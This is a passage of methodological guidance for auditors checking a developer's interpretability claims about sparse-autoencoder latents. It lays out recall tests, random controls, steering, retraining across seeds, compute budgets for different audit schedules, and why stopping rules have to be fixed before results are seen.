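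On the second day, the auditors start testing the named feature on 20 clear positives. If the developer claims 90% recall and the latent misses six or more of the 20, they stop testing that label. A latent with 90% recall would miss that many about 1% of the time, and one with 50% recall about 98% of the time. The developer can propose a narrower label, but testing it would require new texts. The auditors use the remaining time to rate 50 random latents, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points if the share is 70%.

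Auditors who have two weeks begin with the same steps and stopping rules. They should start training the random controls on the second day, because the 60 GPU-hours take less than eight hours on eight GPUs and can run unattended. Steering comes after the held-out tests. If the auditors have required the named latent to beat all 20 controls, they can stop as soon as one control does better. If the developer's argument depends on an inactive latent, they should run positive controls instead of steering.

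With three months, the auditors have time to retrain the dictionary, but they should do so only if the developer makes a claim about the model's own features and not just about what one latent detects. Before retraining, they should ask for any other runs the developer has kept. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes versions of some dictionaries trained with other random seeds. Its dictionaries for instruction-tuned models don't count as independent runs, because their training started from the dictionaries for the pretrained models.

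If no other runs exist, the auditors should retrain twice before committing to all five runs. A latent that recurs in 95% of runs would be missing from both only one time in 400. If the latent is missing from both, and no small group of latents does the same job, they can reject the claim that it recurs that reliably and save about 1,600 GPU-hours.

In all three schedules, the auditors have to write down the stopping rules before seeing any results. Stopping as soon as a result looks good is especially misleading. If auditors test for a difference after each of five equal batches of data and stop at the first result significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive is about 14% rather than 5%.
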